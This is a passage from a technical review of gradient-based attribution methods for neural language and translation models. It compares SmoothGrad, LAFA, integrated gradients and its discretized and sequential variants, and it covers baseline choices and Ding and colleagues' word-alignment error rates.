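Here Δ is the Laplacian, the sum of the second derivatives, which measures how much a function curves up or down overall. For ReLU networks, whose slopes change abruptly, the right-hand side becomes σ² times the Laplacian of the blurred score S_σ, which is always smooth.

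The formula holds in a one-entry example with S = x², x = 1 and σ = 0.5. The clean form averages 2(1 + ε) × 1, which gives 2. The noisy form averages 2(1 + ε)², which gives 2 × (1 + 0.25) = 2.5. The second derivative is 2 everywhere, so the formula gives the same difference, 0.25 × 2 = 0.5.

Multiplying by the clean embedding is the better default, because the noisy embedding mixes a word's estimated contribution with a measure of curvature, which is a different quantity. This curvature term is negative where the model's score curves downwards, as it does around a peak, and it sums over hundreds of embedding entries. Multiplying by the noisy embedding also increases the sampling error. In a linear model the gradient is constant, so the clean embedding gives the exact answer from one sample, while each noisy product varies with a standard deviation of σ times the length of the gradient.

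The 2019 and 2021 descriptions refer to averaging the scores of the noisy samples, which fits either form. Ding and Koehn released the code for the language-model tests as *tarsius*, with the model code in two separate packages, awd-lstm-lm for the LSTM and QRNN and fairseq for the Transformer. The *tarsius* instructions don't give the formula, and those for *meerkat* describe only recording gradients and calculating scores later, so neither project's documentation shows which embedding multiplied the gradients. Anyone reusing the code can calculate both forms from the same noisy samples with almost no extra computation and check whether the ranking changes.

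### Too little noise and too much

With too little noise, SmoothGrad averages only over inputs very close to the original. In the rapidly fluctuating function above, the averaged slope at σ = 0.001 could still have the wrong sign. A saturated input needs even more noise. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is flat above x = 1, so its SmoothGrad slope at x = 2 is the probability that the noise moves the input below 1. This is about 2 per cent at σ = 0.5 and 16 per cent at σ = 1, where the noise's standard deviation is half the input.

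With too much noise, the model receives vectors that resemble no word. This can happen even when σ looks small, because embeddings have so many entries. For an embedding with d entries, the noise vector added to a word has a length close to σ√d, which hardly varies from sample to sample. With σ = 0.15 and d = 512, the length is about 3.4, give or take 0.1. Nearly all of SmoothGrad's samples then lie in a thin shell at that distance from the word's embedding, rather than in its immediate surroundings.

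The noise has a standard deviation of only 0.15 along any one direction, however. In the made-up case of embeddings with length 1, two unrelated words are about 1.4 apart. Noise moves the first word's embedding a total distance of 3.4, but typically only about a tenth of the way towards the second word, or equally far in the opposite direction. So the noise can move an embedding outside the region of real embeddings without showing how the model would respond to a different word. The noisy vector is still nearly always closer to its own word than to an unrelated one, which may explain why a model can sometimes tolerate noise several times longer than the embedding.

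Ding and colleagues found that, in a translation Transformer, weak noise added little beyond local information and strong noise made the alignments almost random.

A simpler form of the second problem occurs in images, where Gaussian noise can push pixel values outside their valid range. In *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied SmoothGrad to 1,000 photographs with a noise level of 20 per cent and 50 samples. Every photograph produced some out-of-range values, which made up 12.62 per cent of all pixel values. In one example, the map settled after about 50 to 70 samples but remained speckled, and they attributed the remaining speckle to out-of-range values. The settling indicates that sampling error wasn't the main cause, but it doesn't rule out other causes, such as a model that really is sensitive to scattered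 pixels.

AdaptGrad's remedy is to give each pixel value its own σ, equal to its distance from the nearer limit divided by about 2.24 at the recommended setting. The noise is therefore greatest in the middle of the range and falls to zero at the limits. This doesn't transfer well to text, because real embeddings are a finite set of points and almost any amount of Gaussian noise moves the input off them. Even if every entry of a noisy embedding stayed between the smallest and largest values in the embedding table, the result still wouldn't correspond to a word in the vocabulary. AdaptGrad would also add the least noise to the entries with the most extreme values, and there is no obvious reason to do that in an embedding.

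Another option is to train the model with noise, so that noisy inputs resemble its training data. Smilkov and colleagues found that this also made image classifiers' maps cleaner, and that using noise in both training and explanation worked best. But retraining changes the model, so this method can't explain a language model already in use.

### Similar texts instead of random noise

Locally Aggregated Feature Attribution (LAFA), which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses gradients on real texts similar to the input, because similar texts often share important words. In their example, a product description of a computer, the important features include the brand, the processor and the amount of memory. A single gradient may not show that the memory matters, but gradients on descriptions of similar computers may.

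LAFA first searches a dataset for neighbours of the text. It represents each text by the activations of a hidden layer in the model under study and keeps those within a set distance. Zhang and colleagues set this threshold at a fixed quantile of the distances between all pairs. They avoided a separate sentence-encoding model because it would add a second black box to the explanation.

The second step computes the gradient for the original text and for each neighbour, and scores every word by the sum of its squared gradient entries. The third step adds the neighbours' scores to the original ones. If m(w) is the original score of word w, its LAFA score is

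m(w) + λ (1/M) Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) Σₖ K(h, hᵢₖ) mᵢₖ

Here M is the number of neighbours and Tᵢ is the length of neighbour i. The k-th word of neighbour i has embedding hᵢₖ and score mᵢₖ, and h is the embedding of w. The kernel K measures the similarity of two embeddings, so words that resemble w get the most weight. λ sets the influence of the neighbours. A plain average would not work because the texts differ in length and their words don't match position by position.

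Suppose "memory" scores 0.1 in the original text. Two neighbouring texts, each ten words long, contain the word once, with scores of 2 and 4. The kernel is 1 for the same word and 0 for any other. The neighbours contribute (2/10 + 4/10)/2 = 0.3, so with λ = 1 the LAFA score is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4.

LAFA, which Zhang and colleagues present as a way of smoothing gradients, differs from SmoothGrad both in where its samples come from and in how it combines their gradients. It squares the gradients before combining them, so opposite signs never cancel, and the result isn't the gradient of a blurred model. If the kernel is never negative, the neighbours can only raise a word's score. When a local fluctuation makes a word's original score too high, LAFA can correct this only by raising the other words' scores by more. It is better suited to correcting for saturation, provided that the same word isn't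 also saturated in the neighbours.

Using real texts as neighbours may also make the scores less faithful to the prediction being explained. Zhang and colleagues argue that the neighbours do no harm because they come from the model's training dataset, but that doesn't show that the model used the same words for each prediction. If the model relied on "memory" in the neighbours but not in the original text, LAFA would still raise the word's score in the original. SmoothGrad at least differentiates the prediction under study, even if its noisy inputs are strange.

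LAFA also needs a collection of comparable examples. Zhang and colleagues designed it for models fine-tuned on a task-specific dataset, which already provides one. For next-word prediction, a neighbour would have to be a similar opening for which the same target word makes sense, and every prediction would need several. Zhang and colleagues note that SmoothGrad or integrated gradients could replace the single gradient in LAFA's second step.

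## How to run integrated gradients on a sequence model

Integrated gradients compares the model's output on the real text with its output on a baseline, a neutral input that stands for the absence of the words. It then divides the difference among the words.

### The formula and the procedure

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the score of entry i of the input as

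IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the model's output, x is the input and x′ is the baseline. As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, so the integral is the average derivative along that line. A program replaces the integral with a sum over m equally spaced points:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1 to m

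For a text of T words whose embeddings have d entries, x and x′ are both tables of T × d numbers. The procedure is the same for an LSTM, a QRNN and a Transformer:

1. Run the model on the real text and fix the output F to explain, including the target word.
2. Choose a baseline embedding for every word.
3. For each k from 1 to m, move all the words' embeddings the fraction k/m of the way from the baseline to their real values.
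4. Run the model on each of these m inputs and backpropagate from F to get one gradient per word.
5. Average each word's m gradients.
6. Multiply the average by the word's embedding minus its baseline, entry by entry, and add up the d products.

The last step is a dot product, which gives each word a signed score. With a zero baseline and m = 1, the procedure reduces to gradient·input.

Some inputs should stay fixed along the path. When Sundararajan and colleagues explained an LSTM translation system, they used a baseline with every embedding set to zero except those of the start and end markers. These markers get a score of zero because their embeddings don't change along the path. A Transformer's position information should also stay fixed, so that only the word embeddings change.

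### Completeness as a numerical check

The scores of all the entries add up to the change in the model's output, a property called completeness:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

Completeness follows from the chain rule. As α increases, F changes at the rate Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂F/∂xᵢ, and integrating that rate from 0 to 1 gives the total change. The scores therefore have the same unit as F. If F is a word's log-probability, and the word's probability rises from 0.0001 at the baseline to 0.6 at the input, the scores add up to ln 6000, or about 8.7.

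The scores should add up to F(x) − F(x′), so comparing their sum with that difference tests whether m, the number of steps, is large enough. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the two within 5 per cent of each other, but they used 100 to 1,000 for the LSTM translator because it was so non-linear. Ding and Koehn used 100 steps, the low end of that range. The check can detect errors caused by using too few steps on a rapidly fluctuating function. For example, x + 0.01 sin(1000x) rises by 1.008 between 0 and 1, but ten steps give a score of −0.74, which has the wrong sign. A hundred steps give 0.97.

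Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, measured the error in the sum of the word scores for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, when it classified the sentiment of film reviews. The error fell from 8.1 per cent at 10 steps to 3.4 at 30, 1.2 at 100 and 0.7 at 300. However, blanking the top-scoring words worsened the model's predictions by about the same amount at every number of steps. Once the error is small, further steps do little to improve the explanation. The check also misses errors that cancel between words, because it measures only the accuracy of the sum.

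Taking a norm in step 6 breaks completeness. In the toy model S = a₁ − 4a₂ + b₁ + b₂, with a zero baseline, the entry scores for "very good" are (2, −2) for "very" and (2, 1) for "good". They sum to 0 for "very" and 3 for "good", which together equal the total rise of 3. The L2 norms are 2.83 and 2.24, which add up to 5.06 and rank "very" above "good". Liu and colleagues took the L2 norm in their version for large language models. Anyone who does the same should run the completeness check first.

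### Saturation, and whether SmoothGrad cures it

At x = 2, the saturated function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has a vanilla gradient of 0. With a baseline of 0, the path runs from 0 to 2, and the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average slope is therefore 1/2, and multiplying it by 2 − 0 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the rise in the output.

SmoothGrad's average slope at x = 2 is the probability that the noise is below −1.

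| Method at x = 2 | Average slope | Slope × input |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 0 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.3 | 0.0004 | 0.0009 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 1 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Ding and colleagues claimed in 2019 that SmoothGrad alleviates saturation, but here it does so only if the noise is about as large as the distance from the input to the sloped region. At σ = 0.3, all 30 samples would miss that region in about 99 per cent of runs, and the score would be exactly zero. Stronger noise doesn't reliably give the right score either. As σ grows, the average slope approaches 1/2 for any input, so the score approaches 1 at x = 2 but 1.5 at x = 3, where the output has still risen by only 1. Integrated gradients gives 1 in both cases.

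The claim also fails in higher dimensions. If the flat region ends at a planar boundary a distance D away, the probability that the noise crosses it depends only on D/σ. For σ = 0.15 and a boundary 0.5 away, half the length of a typical embedding in the earlier made-up case, that probability is again 0.0004. A real network has many boundaries, some of them closer, so SmoothGrad may relieve mild saturation. But smoothing could also help by cancelling rapid fluctuations, so an improvement doesn't show that it relieved saturation.

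Integrated gradients can also return zero. In an example from Pramanik and colleagues, a ReLU stays off along the whole path, so every gradient and every score is zero. The output is the same at both ends of the path, so there is no change to attribute, although they count the result as a failure. They also warn that smooth activation functions can produce tiny gradients and near-zero scores. Completeness limits this risk, because the scores can sum to nearly zero only when the two outputs nearly match. The main difficulty is finding a baseline that gives a change in output worth explaining.

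### What the axioms settle

Sundararajan and colleagues justified the method with axioms rather than experiments because, they argued, tests on altered inputs can't distinguish a bad attribution method from a model that behaves oddly on unusual inputs. Their first axiom, Sensitivity(a), requires a feature to get a non-zero score if the input and baseline differ only in that feature and produce different outputs. The vanilla gradient violates this axiom in the saturated example, but any method that satisfies completeness meets it. The second axiom, implementation invariance, requires identical scores for two networks that compute the same function. SmoothGrad satisfies this axiom too, as *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out.

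Many paths other than a straight line also give complete scores. The straight line is the only single path that always gives equal credit to interchangeable features with the same input value and the same baseline value. Averaging over several paths can also do this, but can give different scores. For the function min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, the smaller value that limits the output. The Shapley–Shubik method, which raises the features one at a time and averages over both orders, gives each feature 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues considered the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. Sarpong and Commey also caution that each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

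Another axiom in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) requires the scores to stay the same when an engineer shifts or stretches the input and baseline together and adjusts the model to compensate. Gradient·input violates this axiom, as the toy model with shifted embeddings showed. Integrated gradients gives "very" the same score before and after the shift if the baseline moves too, because x − x′ doesn't change. Keeping the zero vector as the baseline after the shift amounts to choosing a different baseline.

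### Zero, padding and mask baselines

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and gives an output near zero. An output near zero suits a probability but not a log-probability, where zero means certainty. It also suits the contrast ℓ("doesn't") − ℓ("don't"), because a value near zero means that the model gives the two words about the same probability, so the baseline is neutral, as the condition is meant to ensure.

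Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced integrated gradients, chose the zero vector as the baseline for text. They reasoned that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so a zero embedding represents a word with no importance. They acknowledged that it isn't a valid input, which means the model must respond sensibly to a vector it has probably never received. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that autoregressive models, which predict each word from the ones before it, never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing information. Liu and colleagues report that integrated gradients with a zero baseline works poorly on large language models because distortions near the empty input dominate the scores, especially those from attention sinks, which are positions that attract heavy attention whatever they contain. However, *GrAInS* (2025) found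 integrated gradients the most reliable of the gradient methods it compared on large models.

Padding is a filler token that makes the texts in a batch equally long. Using it as a baseline assumes that the model reads a row of padding as neutral text, but models usually learn to ignore those positions. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, objects that the padding embedding is untrained and could by chance lie close to a meaningful word. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, instead suspect that training may have changed it. Either could be true of a particular model, so the embedding is worth checking.

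The mask token requires a model that learned to fill in masked words, as BERT and its relatives did. Sinha Roy and Kundu measured the model's output for baselines of different lengths:

| Baseline | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All mask | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| All padding | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

The mask baseline was nearly neutral for longer texts but no better than padding for a single token. Training also masks only part of each text, so a text made entirely of masks is still unusual. Models such as GPT-2 have no mask token, so Enguehard uses padding for them instead.

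Enguehard compared the padding and mask tokens as baselines using log-odds, the average change in the log-probability of the predicted class after blanking the top-scoring 20 per cent of words. A more negative value is better. For integrated gradients on DistilBERT, with film-review sentences from SST2, the value was −0.954 with padding and −1.96 with the mask. Part of the difference may come from the test. Gradient·input uses no baseline, yet its value on RoBERTa also changed, from −0.318 to −0.199. Perhaps the test used a different token to blank words in each comparison. On DistilBERT, however, gradient·input barely changed, so the mask still has a large advantage there.

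### Discretized paths

Whatever the baseline, the points between it and a real embedding usually don't correspond to any word. Sanyal and Ren argue that gradients at these points can be unreliable because the model was trained only on real embeddings. Their method, Discretized Integrated Gradients (DIG), bends the path so that it passes close to word embeddings.

The algorithm starts at the input word and works back towards the baseline. At each step it looks among the current word's nearest neighbours in the vocabulary, up to 500 of them, and picks an anchor word. It then adjusts the anchor's embedding so that no entry overshoots or doubles back on its way to the baseline. The adjusted embedding becomes a point on the path, and the search continues from the anchor. One version, Greedy, picks the neighbour that needs the smallest adjustment. The other, MaxCount, picks the neighbour with the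 most entries already in range. Because the steps are unequal, the score multiplies each gradient by the length of its own step:

DIGᵢ(x) ≈ Σₖ ∂F(xᵏ)/∂xᵢ × (xᵢᵏ⁺¹ − xᵢᵏ)

Sanyal and Ren tested discretized integrated gradients (DIG) with BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa on three sets of film reviews, using padding as the baseline. They reported that DIG performed best in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. On SST2 with DistilBERT, log-odds improved from −0.950 to −1.259, and the average distance from a path point to the nearest word fell from 0.344 to 0.227. People who ranked explanations of 50 sentences from each of two datasets also preferred DIG to integrated gradients, which is evidence that its explanations are plausible to readers.

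The link between closeness to words and better scores is weaker than the theory implies. For RoBERTa on IMDB, a set of long reviews, paths closer to words had worse log-odds. Sanyal and Ren also tried picking anchors at random from the entire vocabulary. For DistilBERT on IMDB, this scored −0.834, compared with −0.446 for integrated gradients and −0.878 for the best version of DIG, so DIG's search for anchors accounted for little of the gain.

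DIG also complicates the completeness check, because adding steps lengthens the path instead of dividing it more finely. The error rose from 2.3 per cent at 10 steps to 11.0 per cent at 300. To reduce it, Sanyal and Ren insert the midpoint between each pair of neighbouring points. Doing this three times cut the error at 30 steps from 4.9 to 1.9 per cent, but log-odds worsened slightly, from −1.259 to −1.181.

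### One word at a time

Enguehard raised a different objection. Both methods move every word at once, so the intermediate sentence may mean something else or nothing at all. Sequential Integrated Gradients (SIG) keeps the other words fixed and moves one word in a straight line from the mask token to its real embedding. If x̄ⁱ is the sentence with word i masked, the score of entry j of that word is

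SIGᵢⱼ(x) = (xᵢⱼ − x̄ᵢⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x̄ⁱ + α(x − x̄ⁱ))/∂xᵢⱼ dα

The program repeats this for every word, sums over the entries and divides all the scores by a common norm. On the same three models and three kinds of reviews, with the mask as baseline, SIG had better (lower) log-odds than integrated gradients in eight of nine combinations. For BERT on SST2, SIG scored −1.19 and integrated gradients −0.981. SIG takes N times as many passes for a sentence of N words, but with only 10 steps it still scored −1.14, while integrated gradients scored −0.999 with 250 steps and about the same running time.

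Completeness now holds separately for each word:

Σⱼ SIGᵢⱼ(x) = F(x) − F(x̄ⁱ)

The right-hand side is the effect of masking the word and running the model again. With an exact integral, SIG therefore ranks words in the same order as erasure with the mask token. For a 25-word sentence, SIG with 50 steps needs 1,250 forward and backward passes, while erasure needs 26 forward passes. The test that SIG did well on also blanks words and measures the effect on the output, so it favours a score that measures nearly the same thing.

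SIG also brings back a form of saturation. Suppose two words contribute a = 1 and b = 1 to the output 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b). Either word is enough to bring the output to 1, so removing just one changes nothing, and SIG gives both words a score of zero. Integrated gradients moves both words from the baseline at the same time and gives each 1/2. If the output instead depends on both words being present, SIG can give each of them full credit. Its scores for a sentence don't add up to the total change in output.

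### Keeping the discretized path near the line

Sinha Roy and Kundu also kept the path close to words, but objected that DIG's points can lie far from the straight line and bunch together. Their method, Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients (UDIG), first places equally spaced points on the line, then searches for an anchor word near each one. It selects and adjusts the anchors as DIG does and uses the mask token as its baseline. They tested it on BERT and DistilBERT for sentiment and on BERT for finding answers in a passage.

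The log-odds for DistilBERT on SST2 show how much the baseline affects the comparison:

| Study | Baseline | Integrated gradients | DIG | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanyal and Ren | Padding | −0.950 | −1.259 | – |
| Enguehard | Padding | −0.954 | −1.222 | SIG: −1.993 |
| Enguehard | Mask | −1.96 | −1.69 | SIG: −2.02 |
| Sinha Roy and Kundu | Mask for UDIG | −0.950 | −1.229 | UDIG: −1.653 |

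Enguehard's results confirm DIG's advantage only for the padding baseline. DIG had better log-odds than integrated gradients in eight of nine combinations with padding, but integrated gradients had better log-odds in all nine with the mask baseline. SIG's lead on DistilBERT also nearly disappeared with the mask baseline.

UDIG's gain is hard to interpret because the integrated gradients figures in the last row match Sanyal and Ren's padding results, so the comparison seems to change both the path and the baseline. Enguehard's plain integrated gradients with a mask scored better than UDIG on DistilBERT and slightly worse on BERT (−0.981 against −1.024), though differences in the test could affect both comparisons.

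With 30 steps each, UDIG took six times as long as integrated gradients. Its median completeness error ranged from 15 to 31 per cent, which is lower than the 30 to 110 per cent that Sinha Roy and Kundu measured for DIG but far above the usual 5 per cent target. None of the three studies tested a recurrent model or next-word prediction, so the straight path with a carefully chosen baseline is the sensible starting point for those uses.

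### Adding noise to integrated gradients

Smilkov and colleagues noted that SmoothGrad's averaging can be applied to any gradient-based method. With integrated gradients, this means computing the full set of scores for each of n noisy copies of the input, then averaging them. They found that this made image maps look more coherent, but they didn't test it on text.

A program can add the noise to the input alone or to the input and the baseline together. Adding the same noise ε to both shifts the whole path sideways and leaves x − x′ unchanged. As with SmoothGrad, the average gradient at each path point is the gradient of a blurred model, F_σ, so the procedure computes integrated gradients for that model. The scores add up to

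F_σ(x) − F_σ(x′)

If only the input gets noise, the attributions sum to F_σ(x) − F(x′), the difference between a smoothed output and an unsmoothed one. The noise also enters the multiplier, which adds the same curvature term as in SmoothGrad with a noisy embedding. In the saturated example at σ = 1, the total is about 0.92 with noise on the input alone and exactly 1 when the same noise shifts both the input and the baseline. In either case, the completeness check must use outputs averaged over many noisy runs, not just the output for the clean text.

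With 30 noisy copies and 100 steps, one prediction takes 3,000 forward and backward passes. At the speeds Liu and colleagues measured, that is nearly five minutes if the passes run one after another, compared with about ten seconds for integrated gradients alone. Drawing fresh noise at each of the 100 path points, and applying it only there, takes only 100 passes. The expected result is the same as for 30 copies with the same shift at both ends of the path, but the sampling error is larger.

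Smoothing also has less to fix in integrated gradients, because averaging along the path already cancels many small fluctuations. For example, the exact score for x + 0.01 sin(1000x), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, is 1.008 without any added noise. Noise could still stabilize how the total is split between words, which completeness doesn't control, but it also moves points on the path even further from real embeddings.

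*Noiser* (2025) describes a related method, Gradient SHAP, as taking gradients at randomly chosen points between the input and a set of baselines. Gradient SHAP had better log-odds than integrated gradients in four of nine combinations in Sanyal and Ren's tests with padding, but did worse in all nine in Enguehard's tests with the mask.

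## Word alignment in translation models: the effect of smoothing

The 2019 study by Ding and colleagues appears to be the earliest controlled comparison to vary architecture, aggregation scheme and smoothing together. They used attributions to link the words of a translation to the words of the source sentence, then compared these links with reference links.

### The task and its error rate

According to *End-to-End Neural Word Alignment Outperforms GIZA++* (2020), researchers most often compare automatic links with human ones by the alignment error rate (AER). Annotators mark clear links as sure and debatable ones as possible, and every sure link also counts as possible. If A is the set of predicted links, S the sure links and P the possible ones, then

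AER = 1 − (|A ∩ S| + |A ∩ P|) / (|A| + |S|)

Suppose a sentence has four sure links and two that are only possible. A method predicts five links, of which three are sure, one is only possible and one is wrong. Its AER is 1 − (3 + 4)/(5 + 4) ≈ 0.22, which papers usually write as 22. If every translated word had exactly one correct source word and the method predicted one link per word, AER would be the percentage of wrong links.

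### Three translators and two ways of decoding

A translation model has an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation one word at a time from the source and the words written so far. Ding and colleagues trained convolutional, LSTM and Transformer translation models in both directions for three language pairs. The training data contained 1.9 million sentence pairs for German–English, 1.1 million for French–English and 0.4 million for Romanian–English. The test sets, in which people had marked the matching words, contained 508, 447 and 248 sentence pairs respectively. Ding and colleagues used the data and scripts from *Adding Interpretable Attention to Neural Translation Models Improves Word Alignment*, in which Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero (2019) trained an extra attention layer to align words.

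For each word of the translation, the program scores every source word and links the translated word to the source word with the highest score. An attribution method can therefore rank the other source words wrongly without affecting AER.

In forced decoding, the program feeds the human translation to the decoder and differentiates the probability of each of its words, even where the model would have chosen another. Ding and colleagues then merged the links from the two translation directions, starting with the links that both directions share and adding neighbouring links from either one.

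In free decoding, word alignments are computed for the model's own translations, which have no human-made links. Ding and colleagues therefore used fast-align, a statistical word aligner, to make the reference. They counted links that it found in both directions as sure and the others as possible. This test measures agreement with another program, but it avoids a problem with forced decoding, which can require an explanation for a word to which the model gave a low probability.

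### AER with and without smoothing

Ding and colleagues tested gradient·input, the mean absolute gradient and the decoder's attention weights over the source, each with and without smoothing. The table gives the alignment error rate (AER) before and after smoothing for German–English under forced decoding, with both directions merged.

| Model | Gradient·input | Mean absolute gradient | Attention weights |
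|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 26.8 → 22.3 | 35.3 → 39.3 | 37.5 → 41.2 |
| LSTM | 38.6 → 23.7 | 33.5 → 31.5 | 36.9 → 40.0 |
| Transformer | 77.4 → 29.0 | 43.7 → 30.3 | 42.3 → 48.6 |

Smoothing helped gradient·input on every architecture and language pair. For the merged alignments, it lowered AER by 3 to 5 points on the convolutional models, 11 to 17 on the LSTMs and 38 to 59 on the Transformers. Including single directions and free decoding, the study compared gradient·input with and without smoothing in 45 cases, and smoothing lowered AER in all of them.

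For the mean absolute gradient, the effect of smoothing depended on the architecture. Smoothing lowered AER in all 15 comparisons on the Transformer and raised it in 13 of 15 on the convolutional model. On the LSTM, it lowered AER by 0.7 to 3.3 points in all ten German and French comparisons but raised it in all five Romanian ones, where the models had the least training data. The large improvement in translation Transformers conflicts with Ding and Koehn's later statement (2021) that smoothing doesn't help norms.

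Much of the Transformer's 48-point gain with gradient·input reflects a very poor starting point. Without smoothing, the signed gradient linked most words wrongly, whereas the mean absolute gradient started at an AER of 43.7. After smoothing, the two schemes finished 1.3 points apart. Under forced decoding, the mean absolute gradient had the lower AER in three of the six single directions and tied in one. The choice of scheme therefore mattered much less on the Transformer after smoothing, but it still made a 17-point difference on the convolutional model.

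For the German–English LSTM and Transformer, gradient·input beat the mean absolute gradient only after smoothing. A researcher who chooses between the two methods using unsmoothed gradients and then adds smoothing can therefore end up with the worse one.

The ranking of the architectures also changed. Ding and colleagues reported that the convolutional models made the fewest alignment errors and the Transformers the most, whatever the method. That holds for gradient·input, but the smoothed mean absolute gradient reverses the order for German–English, with AERs of 39.3 for the convolutional model, 31.5 for the LSTM and 30.3 for the Transformer. AER therefore can't show which architecture has learned better alignments unless the aggregation scheme is known to suit each one.

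The mean absolute results are weak evidence about the mechanism, because it isn't clear whether the code averaged the noisy gradients before or after taking absolute values. If it averaged them after, the Transformer's gain must have come from measuring typical steepness over a neighbourhood instead of at one point. If it averaged them before, cancellation between the gradients may also have contributed.

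Smoothing also helped in free decoding. For German to English, it reduced the alignment error of gradient·input from 18.2 to 13.7 on the convolutional model, from 35.9 to 20.5 on the LSTM and from 76.7 to 26.6 on the Transformer. The smoothed figures for the same direction were higher in forced decoding, at 27.3, 31.4 and 36.4. Ding and colleagues suggest that a model is more confident about its own words, and observed that its translations were often more literal and so easier to align.

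On German–English, fast-align reached a merged AER of 27.0 with the test sentences in its training data and 30.0 without them. GIZA++, an older and slower statistical aligner, reached 21.4. The convolutional model with smoothed gradient·input came close to GIZA++, at 22.3, although it was not trained to align words. On Romanian–English it did slightly better than GIZA++, with 27.2 against 27.9.

### Smoothed attention as a control

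Averaging a model's results over 30 noisy copies might improve any score, as averaging several measurements usually does. To check this, Ding and colleagues averaged the attention weights over noisy copies made the same way. AER rose in 36 of the 45 comparisons, stayed the same in two and fell in seven. All seven improvements were on the Transformer, for English to German and for French–English.

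The control rules out a general benefit from noisy inputs. The convolutional results for the mean absolute gradient support this, since they also got worse with the smoothing that improved gradient·input. These results don't show that noise helps only gradients that were unreliable to begin with. Attention weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to one, so they lack the large positive and negative swings that averaging could cancel, and noise is more likely to harm them than help.

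### The noise level

Ding and colleagues compared four noise levels on one German sentence, "wir glauben nicht, daß wir nur rosinen herauspicken sollten", with the reference translation "we do not believe that we should cherry-pick". With no noise, the Transformer's gradient·input scores looked close to random, and "wir" scored very low for one occurrence of "we", its direct translation. At σ = 0.05, the scores were still too close to the unsmoothed ones. At σ = 0.15, "wir" became the top-scoring source word for that "we", but at σ = 0.3 the alignment was almost random again.

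This example is a single sentence, and the study gives AER only for σ = 0 and σ = 0.15. It shows that, in one case, the useful range of σ has lower and upper limits, but not which value is best or how quickly AER worsens on either side of it.

They did measure how widely the scores were spread at every noise level. Entropy is low when one source word receives nearly all the weight and high when many words share it. These are the averages per target word for German–English under forced decoding:

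| Model | Attention | σ = 0 | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.15 | σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 2.09 | 1.36 | 1.48 | 1.89 | 2.59 |
| LSTM | 1.75 | 1.63 | 2.02 | 2.54 | 2.89 |
| Transformer | 1.73 | 1.91 | 2.63 | 2.76 | 2.85 |

More noise spread the scores more widely in every model. If the entropies use natural logarithms, the Transformer's rise from 1.91 to 2.76 is equivalent to going from an even split among about 7 source words to one among about 16. AER still fell steeply between those two settings, which is possible because the correct word can rank first by a small margin in a flat distribution. A sharp distribution can also be centred on the wrong word. The Transformer's attention weights were more concentrated than the convolutional model's but aligned words less accurately.

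Entropy is therefore a poor guide for choosing σ. When σ increased from 0.15 to 0.3, the Transformer's entropy rose only from 2.76 to 2.85, but the example alignment went from good to almost random. The free-decoding entropies were lower by at most 0.1, so Ding and colleagues concluded that forcing the model to produce human translations added little noise to its behaviour.

### How much the tuning matters

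Ding and colleagues had no separate human-aligned set for tuning, so they used 30 test sentences, left them in the results and marked the affected figures. This overlap can't explain the main finding, because the 30 sentences make up only 6 per cent of the German–English test set. Even if smoothing had removed every error from them and done nothing elsewhere, AER would have fallen by about 5 points rather than 48. The Transformer's largest merged gain, 59 points, came on French–English, which was not used for tuning.

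The tuning matters more for the comparison between architectures, because the convolutional and LSTM models used a noise level chosen for the Transformer. The entropy table suggests that σ = 0.15 affects each model differently, since it raised entropy by 0.53 in the convolutional model, 0.91 in the LSTM and 0.85 in the Transformer. If σ had been tuned for the convolutional model, that model might have gained more from smoothing gradient·input, or lost less with the mean absolute gradient.

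Ding and colleagues also don't report how much AER varies between training runs. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, trained five German-to-English Transformers and found AER standard deviations of 1.4 to 3.7 points for alignments from the best attention layers. Smoothed and unsmoothed scores from one trained model share much of this variation, so differences between them are more reliable than differences between models. Still, the two-point gain for the mean absolute gradient on the German–English LSTM is small enough that the experiment needs repeating.

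Ding and colleagues also didn't test integrated gradients. They tried one other gradient method, guided backpropagation, which is common in image work, but found in preliminary experiments that it didn't work well for alignment.

### Later results on attention

Ding and colleagues reported that smoothed gradient·input beat attention weights by 10 to 20 points. For the Transformer, they averaged the attention heads in the last layer. Later work has weakened their claim about attention, but not their comparison between smoothed and single gradients. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation*, used the same Transformer configuration and three language pairs, and included attention from the layer before the last.

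| Transformer method | German–English | French–English | Romanian–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, last layer (Ding and colleagues) | 42.3 | 33.8 | 43.3 |
| Attention, second-to-last layer | 28.1 | 16.0 | 30.9 |
| Smoothed gradient·input | 29.0 | 15.3 | 32.7 |
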